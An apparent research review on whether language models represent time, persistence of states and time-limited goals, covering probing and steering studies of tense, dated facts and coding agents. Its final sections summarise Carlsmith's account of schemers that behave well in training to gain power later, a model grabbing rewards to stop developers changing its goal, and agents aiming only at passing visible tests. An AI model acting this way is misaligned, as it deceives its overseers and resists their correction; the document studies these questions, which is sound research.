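Such a probe may detect familiarity instead of time. A model's training text covers many events from before its training ended and contains no reports of later ones, so a headline with unfamiliar names or an unexpected combination of familiar ones is more likely to come from the future. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test future events whose plans may appear in the training text, such as the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics for a model trained in 2023, and past events that may be missing from it, such as a minor council election in 1974.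 They could also change the date in the prompt. If the prompt sets the present in 1995, an event from 2001 becomes future without becoming less familiar, and only a probe that tracks time relative to the present should change its output.

A 2025 study by Lingyu Li and colleagues, cited by An and colleagues, found that models compress time logarithmically around a reference point. If that point moved with the date in the prompt, that would be good evidence that models represent "now". If it stayed fixed, it might only reflect how much training text covers each period.

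Behavioural evidence is similarly ambiguous. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models who would hold certain positions in 2050, where the correct answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama-3-8B only 2%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98% but recalled only 33% of the facts about answerable dates, so it may have tended to answer "Unknown" whether or not it had worked out that 2050 was in the future.

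### Facts that hold only for a time

David Beckham played for one team in 1999 and another in 2004, so a question about his team has no single answer without a date. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that connect the year to the right answer. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" and estimated the importance of each connection e between the model's components as

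S(e, T) = log p(o | s, r, T) − log p₋ₑ(o | s, r, T).

Here s is the subject (South Korea), r is the relation (president), T is the year, o is the correct answer, and p₋ₑ is the probability after the connection is removed. If removing a connection halves the probability of the correct answer, its importance is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers kept the important connections and compared the resulting circuits with those for facts that don't change, such as the number of sides of a triangle.

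A few attention heads appeared in almost every circuit for dated facts but not in those for unchanging ones. The researchers called them temporal heads and tested them by setting their output to zero:

| Model (heads removed) | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2) | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (1) | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
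| Phi-3-mini (1) | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The first two columns of scores give the average probability of the correct answer in percent, and the last gives F1 scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The models lost between 12% and 27% of their original score on dated facts and almost nothing elsewhere. The heads contribute to recalling dated facts, but the models keep most of that ability without them.

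The comparison with unchanging facts is weak evidence that the heads respond specifically to facts that can change. "A triangle has three sides" doesn't mention a year, so a head that passes on information from "In 2004" would have nothing to pass on. Testing unchanging facts with a date, such as "In 2004, the capital of France was", would show whether the heads respond to facts that can change or to any year in the prompt. They don't respond only to digits, since the same heads appeared, more weakly, when the prompt replaced the year with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

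Yein Park and colleagues also used the heads to correct mistakes. They averaged a head's output over prompts that Llama-2 answered correctly for a given year, such as one about South Korea's president in 2009, then added the average while the model processed a prompt it had answered for the wrong year. In one case, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president at the time. If none of the source prompts was about Russia, the head must have supplied the year rather than the name.

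When the researchers removed the heads, wrong answers about South Korea became more likely around 2002–2003 and 2007–2008, when the presidency changed hands. They attribute this to uncertainty at the boundary between two terms. Part of the effect may come from the prompts, because South Korea had two presidents in each of 2003 and 2008, so the year alone doesn't determine the answer. A model that represented the start and end of each term should be uncertain about those years and confident about the years between them.

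EvolveBench tests whether models apply dates to what they read. In one example, the question is who was president of the United States on 11 July 2007, and the prompt includes a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in 2024. In another condition, the paragraph is outdated and the question is about the end of 2024. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | No paragraph, past date | Later paragraph, past date | Outdated paragraph, end of 2024 |
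|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 57 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 27 | 39 |
| Phi-4 | 48 | 10 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 11 | 42 |

When given the later paragraph, Phi-4 gave the paragraph's answer 78% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 64%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama-3.1-70B 3%. When the researchers removed the dates from the paragraph, the rate rose to 40% for GPT-4o and 21% for Llama-3.1-70B. These two models, the strongest of the four, had therefore used the dates to decide whether the paragraph applied.

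The outdated paragraphs come close to testing persistence, because the model has to recognise that a former office-holder no longer holds the post. Zhu and colleagues found that outdated paragraphs reduced accuracy less than later ones did, and concluded that models are better at detecting text from the past. But some of the models finished training well before the end of 2024. They may have known fewer of the current answers to begin with, so their accuracy would have had less room to fall.

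Models still have trouble with facts that change, according to newer benchmarks. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), accuracy on evolveQA, which uses dated reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization, was 6% to 31% lower for facts that had changed. Models often wrote an outdated answer but picked the current one from a list of options, so they had the newer information but didn't reliably use it. On OAKS, a 2026 benchmark, models failed to keep track of facts that replaced earlier ones in a stream of text.

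### Does the state still hold?

In these tests, a later fact replaces an earlier one. Often there is no later fact, and a reader has to judge from the statement alone how long it will stay true. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) describes this problem for Wikidata, a public database of facts. An undated statement there can be permanently true, like the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival; true for the subject's whole life so far, like the Eiffel Tower's three floors; or true now but not always, like the Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres. The English present tense doesn't distinguish these cases either. Readers tell them apart using what they know about festivals, towers and glaciers, and there is no verb ending for persistence that a probe could detect.

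*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, an early benchmark for language models with 1,893 questions about common-sense knowledge of time. Of these, 279 concern what the paper calls stationarity, whether a state holds for a very long time or indefinitely. For example, after a sentence about a family buying a farm, a question might ask whether they still own it. The model must label each proposed answer as likely or unlikely, and several answers can be likely.

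| System | F1 | Questions with every answer labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always "likely" | 49.8 | 12.1% |
| BERT | 66.1 | 39.6% |
| BERT, with time units standardised | 69.9 | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.3 | 43.6% |
| Human expert, 100 questions | 87.1 | 75.8% |

These scores combine stationarity with four other categories, such as duration and frequency, so they can't show how well the models judge persistence. Stationarity questions are also easier to get right by luck, because they have only about three proposed answers each. Flipping a coin for each answer would get a whole question right about one time in eight. Duration questions have about nine answers, which reduces the chance to one in 512. In one duration question, about how long a company chairman spoke, BERT failed to distinguish "1 hour" from "9 hours". The researchers suggest that it had associated speeches with the word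 "hour" without estimating a range of plausible lengths. A model could make a similar mistake about persistence if it associated "mayor" with "years" but didn't compare those years with the time that had passed.

Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, asked how new information changes the time for which a statement stays valid. They write TV(s, t) for whether the information in statement s is valid at time t, and define the end of its validity as

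TVd(s) = max {t ≥ tₛ | TV(s, t) = True},

where tₛ is the time at which someone made the statement. "I am driving home from work" is usually out of date after a few hours. If the next message is "There is a massive traffic jam", it probably stays valid for longer. A model has to decide whether the second message shortens, lengthens or doesn't change the validity of the first.

They built 5,055 such pairs from 1,685 posts on Twitter and tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa as well as GPT-3.5. People found the judgements difficult. Annotators chose from eleven options ranging from "less than one minute" to "more than one month", with a separate label for posts without time-sensitive information. The first two annotators settled only about 48% of the posts without a third vote. The researchers discarded posts that stayed valid for more than a month or didn't depend on time at all, so their dataset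 covers drives, meals and appointments, but hardly any of the lasting states for which persistence matters most.

Their definition also treats statements about the past as permanently valid. "The council elected Maria" never becomes false, but the state that the election brought about can end, so a test of persistence has to check whether that state still holds.

Pairing a statement with later information can also help rule out probes that only add up word associations. Suppose "The soup is hot" and "The ice cream is frozen" are each followed by either "Then the stove broke down" or "Then the freezer broke down". A few hours later, the soup has probably gone cold if the stove broke, and the ice cream has probably melted if the freezer did. The other two combinations give no such reason to expect a change. As with the sentences about who finished the book, a probe that only adds up the words'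 contributions can't classify all four combinations correctly. It needs activations in which the model has already related the food to the appliance.

In *Chronocept*, Goel, Pandey and colleagues (2025) represent validity as a curve over time, so it can rise and fall gradually. Annotators drew a curve for each of 1,254 single sentences and 524 longer passages, all written by OpenAI's o1 model. Each curve has a location, a width and a skew on a logarithmic time scale. For a passage about people discussing a philosophical concept, the location is 39.865. The logarithm has base 1.1, so if the unit is a minute, this corresponds to 1.1^39.865, or about 45 minutes.

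The mathematics doesn't describe persistence correctly, however. Goel and colleagues define the probability that a statement stays valid throughout the period from a to b as

∫ₐᵇ p(t) dt,

where p(t) is the height of the curve. Lengthening the period makes this integral larger, but it can only make uninterrupted validity less likely. A better description is a survival curve, which gives the probability that a state lasts beyond time t and can never rise. Suppose a mayor has an 80% chance of still being in office after one year and a 50% chance after three. If she is in office after the first year, her chance of completing the third is 50 / 80, or 62.5%. A model that represents persistence should update its expectation in this way.

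### Persistence inside the model

*Chronocept* also comes close to looking for persistence in activations. Goel and colleagues' systems included a linear regression that predicted the curves from BERT's vectors for the text, which amounts to a linear probe. But they built it to predict validity rather than to explain BERT. Accurate predictions wouldn't show that BERT uses the information, and they could come from the words alone, since "discussing" suggests minutes or hours in almost any sentence.

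In 2024, Constanza Fierro and colleagues studied a related question in MuLan, which compares how models handle facts that can change, such as who is president, with how they handle facts that can't. A model could make that distinction yet be poor at judging whether a fact still holds. For example, it could know that presidents change but not that a president in office today will almost certainly be in office tomorrow.

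The workshop prompts of Tiblias and colleagues come closer to testing whether a fact still holds in one respect, because the answer depends on when a workshop ends, but they state how long each workshop lasts. "Maria is mayor" doesn't state a duration, so the model would have to infer one from facts about elections, compare it with the time that has passed, and revise the result if the input included her resignation.

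## Do "the code works" and "the code will keep working" get distinct representations?

Like "Maria is mayor", "the code works" describes a state without saying how long it lasts. "The code will keep working" adds a claim about the future. There appears to be no published experiment that compares what a model computes for these two sentences, or that examines how a model internally represents "still", "keep" or "no longer". Expectations about the pair are therefore inferences from experiments on tense, on what sentences take for granted, and on models that write code.

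### What each sentence implies

Someone who says "the code works" asserts that it works at the time of speaking. Working is a state, and a state that holds over a period also holds at every instant of it, as Filip points out. The sentence therefore covers the present moment and leaves open how long the code has worked and how long it will keep working. A speaker can add "and it will keep working" or "but it won't keep working" without contradiction.

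"Works" can also describe a disposition to give the right output whenever someone runs the code, even if nobody is running it now. Linguists call such generalisations habituals. Habituals allow exceptions, and Friedrich and colleagues note that "Mary cycles to work" stays true if Mary sometimes takes the train. A habitual may also suggest something about the future, since a generalisation normally covers the next case. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) makes this testable by comparing two accounts of how people judge sentences like "Mary smokes", by how often she has smoked or by how often they expect her to smoke. If expectation matters, a reader who concludes from "the code works" that it will probably work tomorrow is reading the sentence normally. The speaker can still cancel that conclusion with "but not for long".

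In "the code will keep working", "will" moves the time forward and "keep" introduces a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. Presuppositions typically survive negation and questions. "The code won't keep working" and "Will the code keep working?" both normally imply that the code works now, whereas "the code won't work" does not. The original sentence therefore presupposes W(S) and asserts W(t) for every t from S up to some contextual limit, such as the next release.

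"Still" connects the present to the past in a similar way. "The code still works" and "the code no longer works" both presuppose that the code worked earlier, but the first asserts W(S) and the second denies it.

"Keep working" presupposes that the code works at the start of the period in question, which isn't always the present. In "Once the engineer has fixed it, the code will keep working", the code may be broken now. This is useful for experiments because the same clause can appear whether the code works now or is broken.

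"The code will keep working" ordinarily implies "the code works" and adds a claim about the future. A model that understood both sentences would represent the code as working now in each case, so fully separate representations would be a sign of misunderstanding.

### Four senses of "distinct"

Whether the pair gets distinct representations depends on what has to differ:

| What differs | What it would mean | Expectation for current models | Evidence |
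|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | The activations show which words occurred | Yes | Very strong |
| Time reference | They show whether the sentence is about the present or the future, however it is worded | Probably | Moderate |
| Inferences about persistence | They show whether the state continues, however the text conveys it | Plausible when the text makes it clear | Weak |
| Effects on the model | Changing that information changes what the model answers or does | Unknown | Almost none |

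The two sentences clearly differ in how a model represents their word forms, because "will" and "keep" have their own embeddings. The best evidence that models also represent the difference in time is that researchers can steer the tense of a model's verbs, and that a year in the prompt can determine whether a model writes "was" or "will". This evidence is only moderate because verb form and time agree in most of the sentences used, which makes the two hard to separate.

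Older experiments suggest that a model can encode the forms well and still draw poor inferences from them. In *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019) built a dataset of 11,138 pairs of short sentences that differ in tense and aspect. For example, "George has acquired the house" implies that he owns it, but "George is acquiring the house" does not. A simple classifier on BERT's vectors could tell correct combinations such as "will visit" from incorrect ones such as "will visiting" with 91% accuracy, while always choosing the more common answer scored 61%. But when the researchers used the similarity of two phrases to predict whether one implied the other, BERT's average precision was 0.27. A baseline given only the two verb forms scored 0.35.

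That test put BERT at a disadvantage, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions and implication is not. For example, "has won" implies "has played", but someone who has played may have lost. The low score shows that similar vectors are a poor guide to implication, and BERT may have encoded more than this method could extract. The two annotators also found the pairs hard to label. They initially disagreed on almost 20% of them and reported that everything seemed uncertain once time was involved.

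### Tests of "keep" and "no longer"

In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing "keep". They collected 1,279 passages containing expressions of ten kinds that trigger presuppositions, including aspectual verbs such as "begin", "continue" and "keep". For each passage, they wrote a version with the opposite polarity and a sentence stating the presupposition. For example, "She kept singing" and "She didn't keep singing" would both go with "She had been singing". Five people rated how likely each presupposition was to be true.

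For aspectual verbs such as "keep", negation left people's majority judgement about the presupposition unchanged in about 75% of cases. People accepted the presupposition only without the negation in 11.5% of cases, and only with it in 13%. These verbs are therefore good but imperfect evidence about the earlier state, and a model's predictions about that state should sometimes be uncertain.

The researchers also tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two transformers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These are their accuracies over all ten kinds of expression:

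| How people judged the presupposition | Version | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows with and without negation | Negated | 89% | 89% |
| It follows only without negation | Negated | 33% | 32% |
| It follows only with negation | Not negated | 35% | 39% |

Both models did well in ordinary cases and badly where the context cancelled the presupposition. They may have learned only that the presupposition usually holds when certain words appear, regardless of the rest of the passage. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better. The results also combine "keep" with many other expressions, and they cover only the models' answers, not their internal representations. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on accuracy and examines attention and the influence of individual words, but it studies presuppositions in conditional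 sentences, not persistence.

A system can answer questions about "no longer" correctly by using a simple rule. One question in bAbI, an early set of artificial reading tasks, is whether Fred is in the office after the text "Fred is no longer in the office". *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering* (2017) describes a hand-built system that replaces "is no longer" with "was, and then is not". The system scored 100% on that task. A language model could learn an equivalent rule for each expression and answer questions about "keep", "still" and "no longer" correctly without a common representation of states that continue or end.

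Research on habituals also addresses this question only indirectly. Friedrich and colleagues review classifiers that separate habitual sentences from reports of single events, including one trained on 1,052 hand-labelled sentences covering 57 verbs. They call the results promising but want experiments that control for the verb. Recognising "Mary cycles to work" as habitual is also different from predicting that she will cycle next month.

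### Code that passes now and code that passes later

Coding models offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can check whether the code works. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the activations of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as the models fixed problems in real software. A typical run took about 50 steps of reading, editing and testing. They evaluated every edited version of the code and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the current version passed its tests.

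They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random moment when the code passes higher than a random moment when it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe reached 0.83, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.5. This is evidence that a model working on a program encodes something related to "the code works", even if no sentence in the prompt states it.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the code would pass some number of steps later. For Laguna, on two benchmarks of software problems, the approximate scores were:

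| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that the agents anticipate programs they haven't written yet. But the code's status often stays the same over 25 steps, because half the runs contain two edits or fewer and each label carries over until the next edit. Suppose the code passes half the time and its status 25 steps later is the same in 65% of cases. A probe that perfectly detected the present status and nothing else would then predict the future status with an AUC of 0.65. The researchers compare the AUC of their forecasts with 0.5, not with the AUC that the present status alone would give. A better test would use only moments when the code fails and measure whether the probe can identify those after which the agent will succeed.

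*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model has written any of it. The probe could be measuring how easy the task is, since the length of the prompt alone also predicts success better than chance.

The forecasts in these experiments are also closer to "the code will work" than to "the code will keep working", because the agent may have edited the code before its later status is recorded. Code keeps working if the same version still works when its environment changes. For example, a program that stores years as two digits could pass every test in 1999 and fail in 2000. Researchers could measure this by running the same version again with the computer's clock set forward, or with newer versions of the libraries it uses. Using only programs that pass today, they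 could then test whether a probe can predict which ones will fail later.

### Why separating the sentences proves little

A probe could separate the two sentences by detecting the word "keep" or the length of the sentence. It could even fit random labels, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide almost any 200 points into any two groups. Testing the probe on new sentences catches this memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the probe relies on "keep" if the new sentences also contain that word.

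A direction in a model's activations can separate correct from incorrect programs on one set of tasks but fail on another. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) contrasted activations for correct and incorrect programs and found a direction that ranked programs better than the models' own confidence did. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested how far such directions generalise in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The task was to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, the best method subtracted the average activation for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. For Mistral-7B, it scored 73.5% when the direction came from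 other BigCodeBench tasks, 36.3% with a different benchmark, and 24.6% with artificial tasks.

The researchers suspected that irrelevant differences between the programs, such as variable names and style, were to blame. They made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the versions that failed their tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction computed from these pairs of correct and broken programs separated new pairs of the same kind very accurately, but it did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. A direction can therefore separate closely matched pairs without representing correctness in general. The sentences "the code works" and "the code will keep working" are much less closely matched than those programs.

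### A better set of sentences

More sentences about the same code make it possible to vary one implication at a time:

| Sentence | Worked before | Works now | Works later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code works. | open | yes | open |
| The code still works. | yes | yes | open |
| The code works for now. | open | yes | doubtful |
| The code will work. | open | open | yes |
| The code will keep working. | open | yes | yes |
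| The code no longer works. | yes | no | open |

"Works" and "still works" differ only in what they imply about the past. "Will work" and "will keep working" make the same claim about the future, but only "will keep working" normally implies that the code works already. A probe that responds to words for continuation would group "still works" with "will keep working", even though "still works" doesn't imply that the code will work in the future.

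Each of these contrasts still comes with a telltale word. Combining "keep" and "stop" with "will" and "won't" removes that problem, and adding "failing" separates persistence from good news:

| Wordings | Works now | State continues | Works later |
|---|---|---|---|
| will keep working; won't stop working | yes | yes | yes |
| won't keep working; will stop working | yes | no | no |
| will keep failing; won't stop failing | no | yes | no |
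| won't keep failing; will stop failing | no | no | yes |

All eight wordings are about the future, so time reference can't explain a difference between them. A probe that only adds up word scores also can't identify the states that continue, for the same reason as with the sentences about who finished the book. Together, the two wordings for continued working contain "will", "won't", "keep" and "stop" once each, as do the two for working that ends, so both pairs have the same total score.

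The columns also distinguish a model that represents whether the current state continues from one that represents only whether the code will work later. The two properties match for working code and are opposite for failing code, so testing only "will keep working" and "will stop working" would not distinguish them.

The "works now" column is less informative, because a probe could succeed by detecting the word "working". For that property, researchers could compare "The code will keep working" with "Once the engineer has fixed it, the code will keep working". They should also check that the model correctly answers questions about all the sentences before probing it. Otherwise, a failure on the "won't" sentences might reflect trouble with negation, which is one possible reason for the low scores of RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

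A test of time reference needs sentence pairs with the same verb form, such as "If the code works today, the team will release it" and the same sentence with "tomorrow" instead. The probe has to read a token after the adverb, such as the comma. Researchers would train the probe on sentences without adverbs, some with "will" and some without. To check that it isn't just detecting the word "tomorrow", they could use "If the code works on Friday" after either "Today is Monday" or "Today is Friday". Neither version implies that the code will continue to work, so a persistence probe should give similar outputs for both.

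Persistence can also be tested with identical wording. "The code works" could follow either "The code relies on a certificate that expires tonight" or "The code relies on a certificate that expires in ten years". The code is likely to fail tomorrow only in the first case. Adding versions in which the code no longer relies on the certificate would prevent a probe from succeeding just by detecting "tonight". If a probe trained on the earlier sentences also worked on these examples, which contain no "keep" or "stop", it would have to be detecting something more general than those words.

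In Mandarin, the choice of particle can show whether the result of a past event still holds. Friedrich and colleagues explain that "tā jìn le fángjiān" means he has entered the room and is still there, whereas with "guo" instead of "le" it means he entered at some point but is no longer there. A probe trained on "still" and "no longer" in English could be tested on this pair. Success would be good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on particular English words, but it would not show that the model represents persistence into the future.

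### What the results would show

Different results would support each sense of "distinct":

| What differs | Probe | Transfer | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | Separates the original pair, even at the embedding layer | Fails when "remain functional" replaces "keep working" | Changes the wording but not the answers |
| Time reference | Separates present from future sentences | Works from "will" to "if the code works tomorrow" | Changes the answer to "Which day is this about?" |
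| Inferences about persistence | Separates states that continue from states that end | Works from "keep" and "stop" to the certificate, and from code to mayors | Changes the answer to "Will it work next week?" but not to "Does it work now?" |
| Effects on the model | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Changes what the model does when nobody asks about the future |

Probes and transfer are not enough for the last row because, as *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes, an external classifier may recover information that the rest of the model's computation can't decode. Steering can also mislead. Suppose that after "the code works", the model gives a 98% probability that the code works now and 60% that it will work next week. If steering towards "continues" changes these to 97% and 85%, the direction might represent persistence, but it might also represent good news or a tendency to answer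 "yes" to questions about the future. Testing the direction on failing code helps to distinguish these possibilities.

These explanations make opposite predictions after "the code fails". If the direction represents persistence, the same steering should make the model less confident that the code will work next week, because the failure would persist. If it represents good news or a tendency to answer "yes", the model should become more confident. Deleting the direction should make the model worse at distinguishing "will keep working" from "won't keep working" without affecting its answers about the present.

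Researchers could test whether persistence information affects behaviour by giving a coding agent a working script and asking it to finish the job, without mentioning next month. If the agent reads that the certificate is about to expire, it should be more likely to renew it or schedule another check. If steering towards "ends" has the same effect without that text, the persistence information influences the agent's actions as well as its answers to questions.

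A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might work out whether a state continues only when a question requires it. A probe at the sentence's full stop would then find nothing, even though a probe at the end of "Will it work next week?" might succeed. Researchers should therefore test both places before concluding that the model represents only the present state.

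## What would distinct representations show about the time limits of a learned goal?

Suppose one of these tests showed that a model represents "the code works" and "the code will keep working" differently, even after researchers controlled for wording and time reference. The researchers would know more about what the model can represent, but no more about what it aims at.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines when training might produce goals that extend past the episode. Its main concern is schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. Such a plan can succeed only after the episode, so a schemer needs a goal that extends that far. But a goal of this kind can also be harmless, such as an agent's goal of writing code that keeps working for years.

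Carlsmith assumes that the models in question have goals, meaning that people can predict what a model will do in new situations by asking what would bring about a certain outcome. He warns that this may be the wrong way to describe a neural network whose behaviour comes from a mix of habits and local rules. If so, the question of when its goal ends may have no clear answer.

### What counts as an episode

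Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can change the model's weights. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

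The two can differ. Suppose an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, the agent should always take the point. Carlsmith cites 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, gave the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, so its estimate for giving stays high even though giving never earns anything on the same day.

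Training may therefore have directly encouraged a goal that extends past the developers' unit. Carlsmith uses "beyond-episode goal" only for goals that extend past the incentivized episode, and from here on "episode" means the incentivized episode.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

One argument is that goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. A model that has five minutes to solve each maths problem may learn the goal "solve the problem", which doesn't expire after five minutes. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler, so training could favour it if training tends towards simple solutions.

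Models may also measure time differently than their developers do. During training, an assistant might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, but 100 clicks can take a minute or a week. Carlsmith thinks this difference makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal confined to the episode has to end at a particular point in calendar time.

Developers sometimes want a model to consider the distant future. A model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Yet its training episodes may last only as long as a conversation. Developers may also reward short-term actions that they expect to increase a company's profit next year. If this works as intended, the model acquires a beyond-episode goal.

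The main counterargument is that training never directly pushes a model towards a beyond-episode goal, and penalises such a goal when it reduces the model's reward. Suppose the maths model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. The letter might make an eventual solution more likely, but the model gets no reward for it, so training makes such behaviour rarer.

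Developers can set up such conflicts on purpose. If they suspect that a model has learned to collect gold coins over all time, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then penalise it for waiting. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might take the coins now to prevent the developers from changing its goal.

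Carlsmith also considers whether training could lengthen a goal's time horizon because a schemer would get more reward. Training changes the weights in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. A model whose goal extends slightly further probably gains nothing by scheming, so there may be no path of small improvements that leads to a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path, since training often finds ones that nobody expected.

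He thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they teach a model to reason about distant consequences. But even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the next century.

### From a concept to a limited goal

Training tasks for coding agents show what would have to be true for a concept of time to limit a goal. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers usually take a real software repository as it was before someone fixed a known problem. The agent edits the code, and the reward depends on whether hidden tests pass on the final version. To get from a distinction in language to a goal that ends with the episode, four claims have to hold:

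1. The model can represent "the tests pass at submission" separately from "the code keeps working".
2. Whatever guides its choices draws on that representation.
3. Training favours the limited goal over the unlimited one.
4. The limit coincides with the end of the episode.

Distinct representations of the two code sentences would support the first claim if they reflected a difference in whether the code will keep working, and not just in wording. The model could then at least represent a time-limited goal, and training could select it. If the model couldn't distinguish the two meanings, anything in it that favoured code that works now would also tend to favour code that keeps working.

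However, an agent could aim at a limited outcome without this distinction. "The tests pass" can describe a single event that is over when the test run ends, whereas "the code works" describes a state that can continue. *SpecBench* (2026) suggests that agents often behave as if they were aiming for the event. It gives coding agents visible tests of individual features and hides tests that combine those features as real users would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Such an agent might not need to represent persistence to stop caring about the code at submission, because it may never have aimed at working code.

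### Steering between sooner and later

The second claim is harder to establish, because a model can represent a distinction without using it to make choices, just as it may encode that an event was unfinished and still answer as if it had been completed. Two experiments from 2026 looked for something inside models that guides choices between sooner and later outcomes.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, studied the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. They wrote 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One was about what to consider when planning an initiative, and its answers were "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They used 400 of the questions to compute a direction, subtracting the average activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term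 answers. As a probe, this direction correctly classified 96% of the answers to the other 100 questions. Its accuracy was 77% on 300 further questions without explicit time words.

One of those further questions is whether the first priority when a system fails is to contain the damage or to redesign the system so that the failure doesn't recur. This resembles the contrast between code that works and code that keeps working. But redesigning the system is also more abstract and less urgent than containing the damage, and the researchers acknowledge that the direction may reflect such differences as well as time.

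They then steered the model along this direction while it chose between answers. They also asked it whether to take one sum of money now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. To summarise the choices at each delay t, they estimated the multiple at which the model would be indifferent between the two sums. With this range of multiples, their formula simplifies to

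m(t) = 100^A(t),

where A(t) is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. If it takes the money now over half the range, m is 10, so the later sum has to be about ten times as large before the model prefers to wait. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| | Steered towards short term | Unsteered | Steered towards long term |
|---|---|---|---|
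| Long-term answers to held-out questions (layer 44) | 33.7% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Later payment chosen (layer 40) | 36.3% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| Multiple needed to wait, averaged over delays (layer 40) | 8.34 | 2.67 | 1.12 |

For a ten-year delay, the multiple was more than 56 times as high when the researchers steered towards the short term as when they steered towards the long term. Steering equally strongly in random directions changed the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 percentage points. The effect on money is good evidence that the direction influences choices about time, because the researchers had computed the direction from a different kind of question.

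Mráz and Shenk's work is weaker evidence about goals. The money question was "What should I choose?", so it measured the model's advice to a user, not what the model itself would pursue. In the experiment with short-term and long-term answers, the strongest steering added a vector 36% to 63% as long as the typical activation, so it may have changed much else. They also didn't test whether telling the model to think long-term would have the same effect.

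A model may also answer such questions by imitating people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), a model explained that it had chosen between payments by estimating a typical human discount rate and working out where a person would switch from one payment to the other. Such explanations aren't always accurate, but a model could choose this way without having a preference of its own. Other models' choices show no stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that for most of the models it tested, the appeal of a later payment didn't vary consistently with its size and delay.

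### Reading a deadline and ignoring it

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a model gets from a time horizon to a choice. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a much smaller relative of the model that Mráz and Shenk studied. Probes distinguished short-term from long-term answers with up to 99.2% accuracy, at layer 26. The activations were also grouped by time horizon, in order from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this ordered arrangement changed into two clusters, one for each choice.

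Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers earlier than probing did. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. At higher steering strengths, the output deteriorated.

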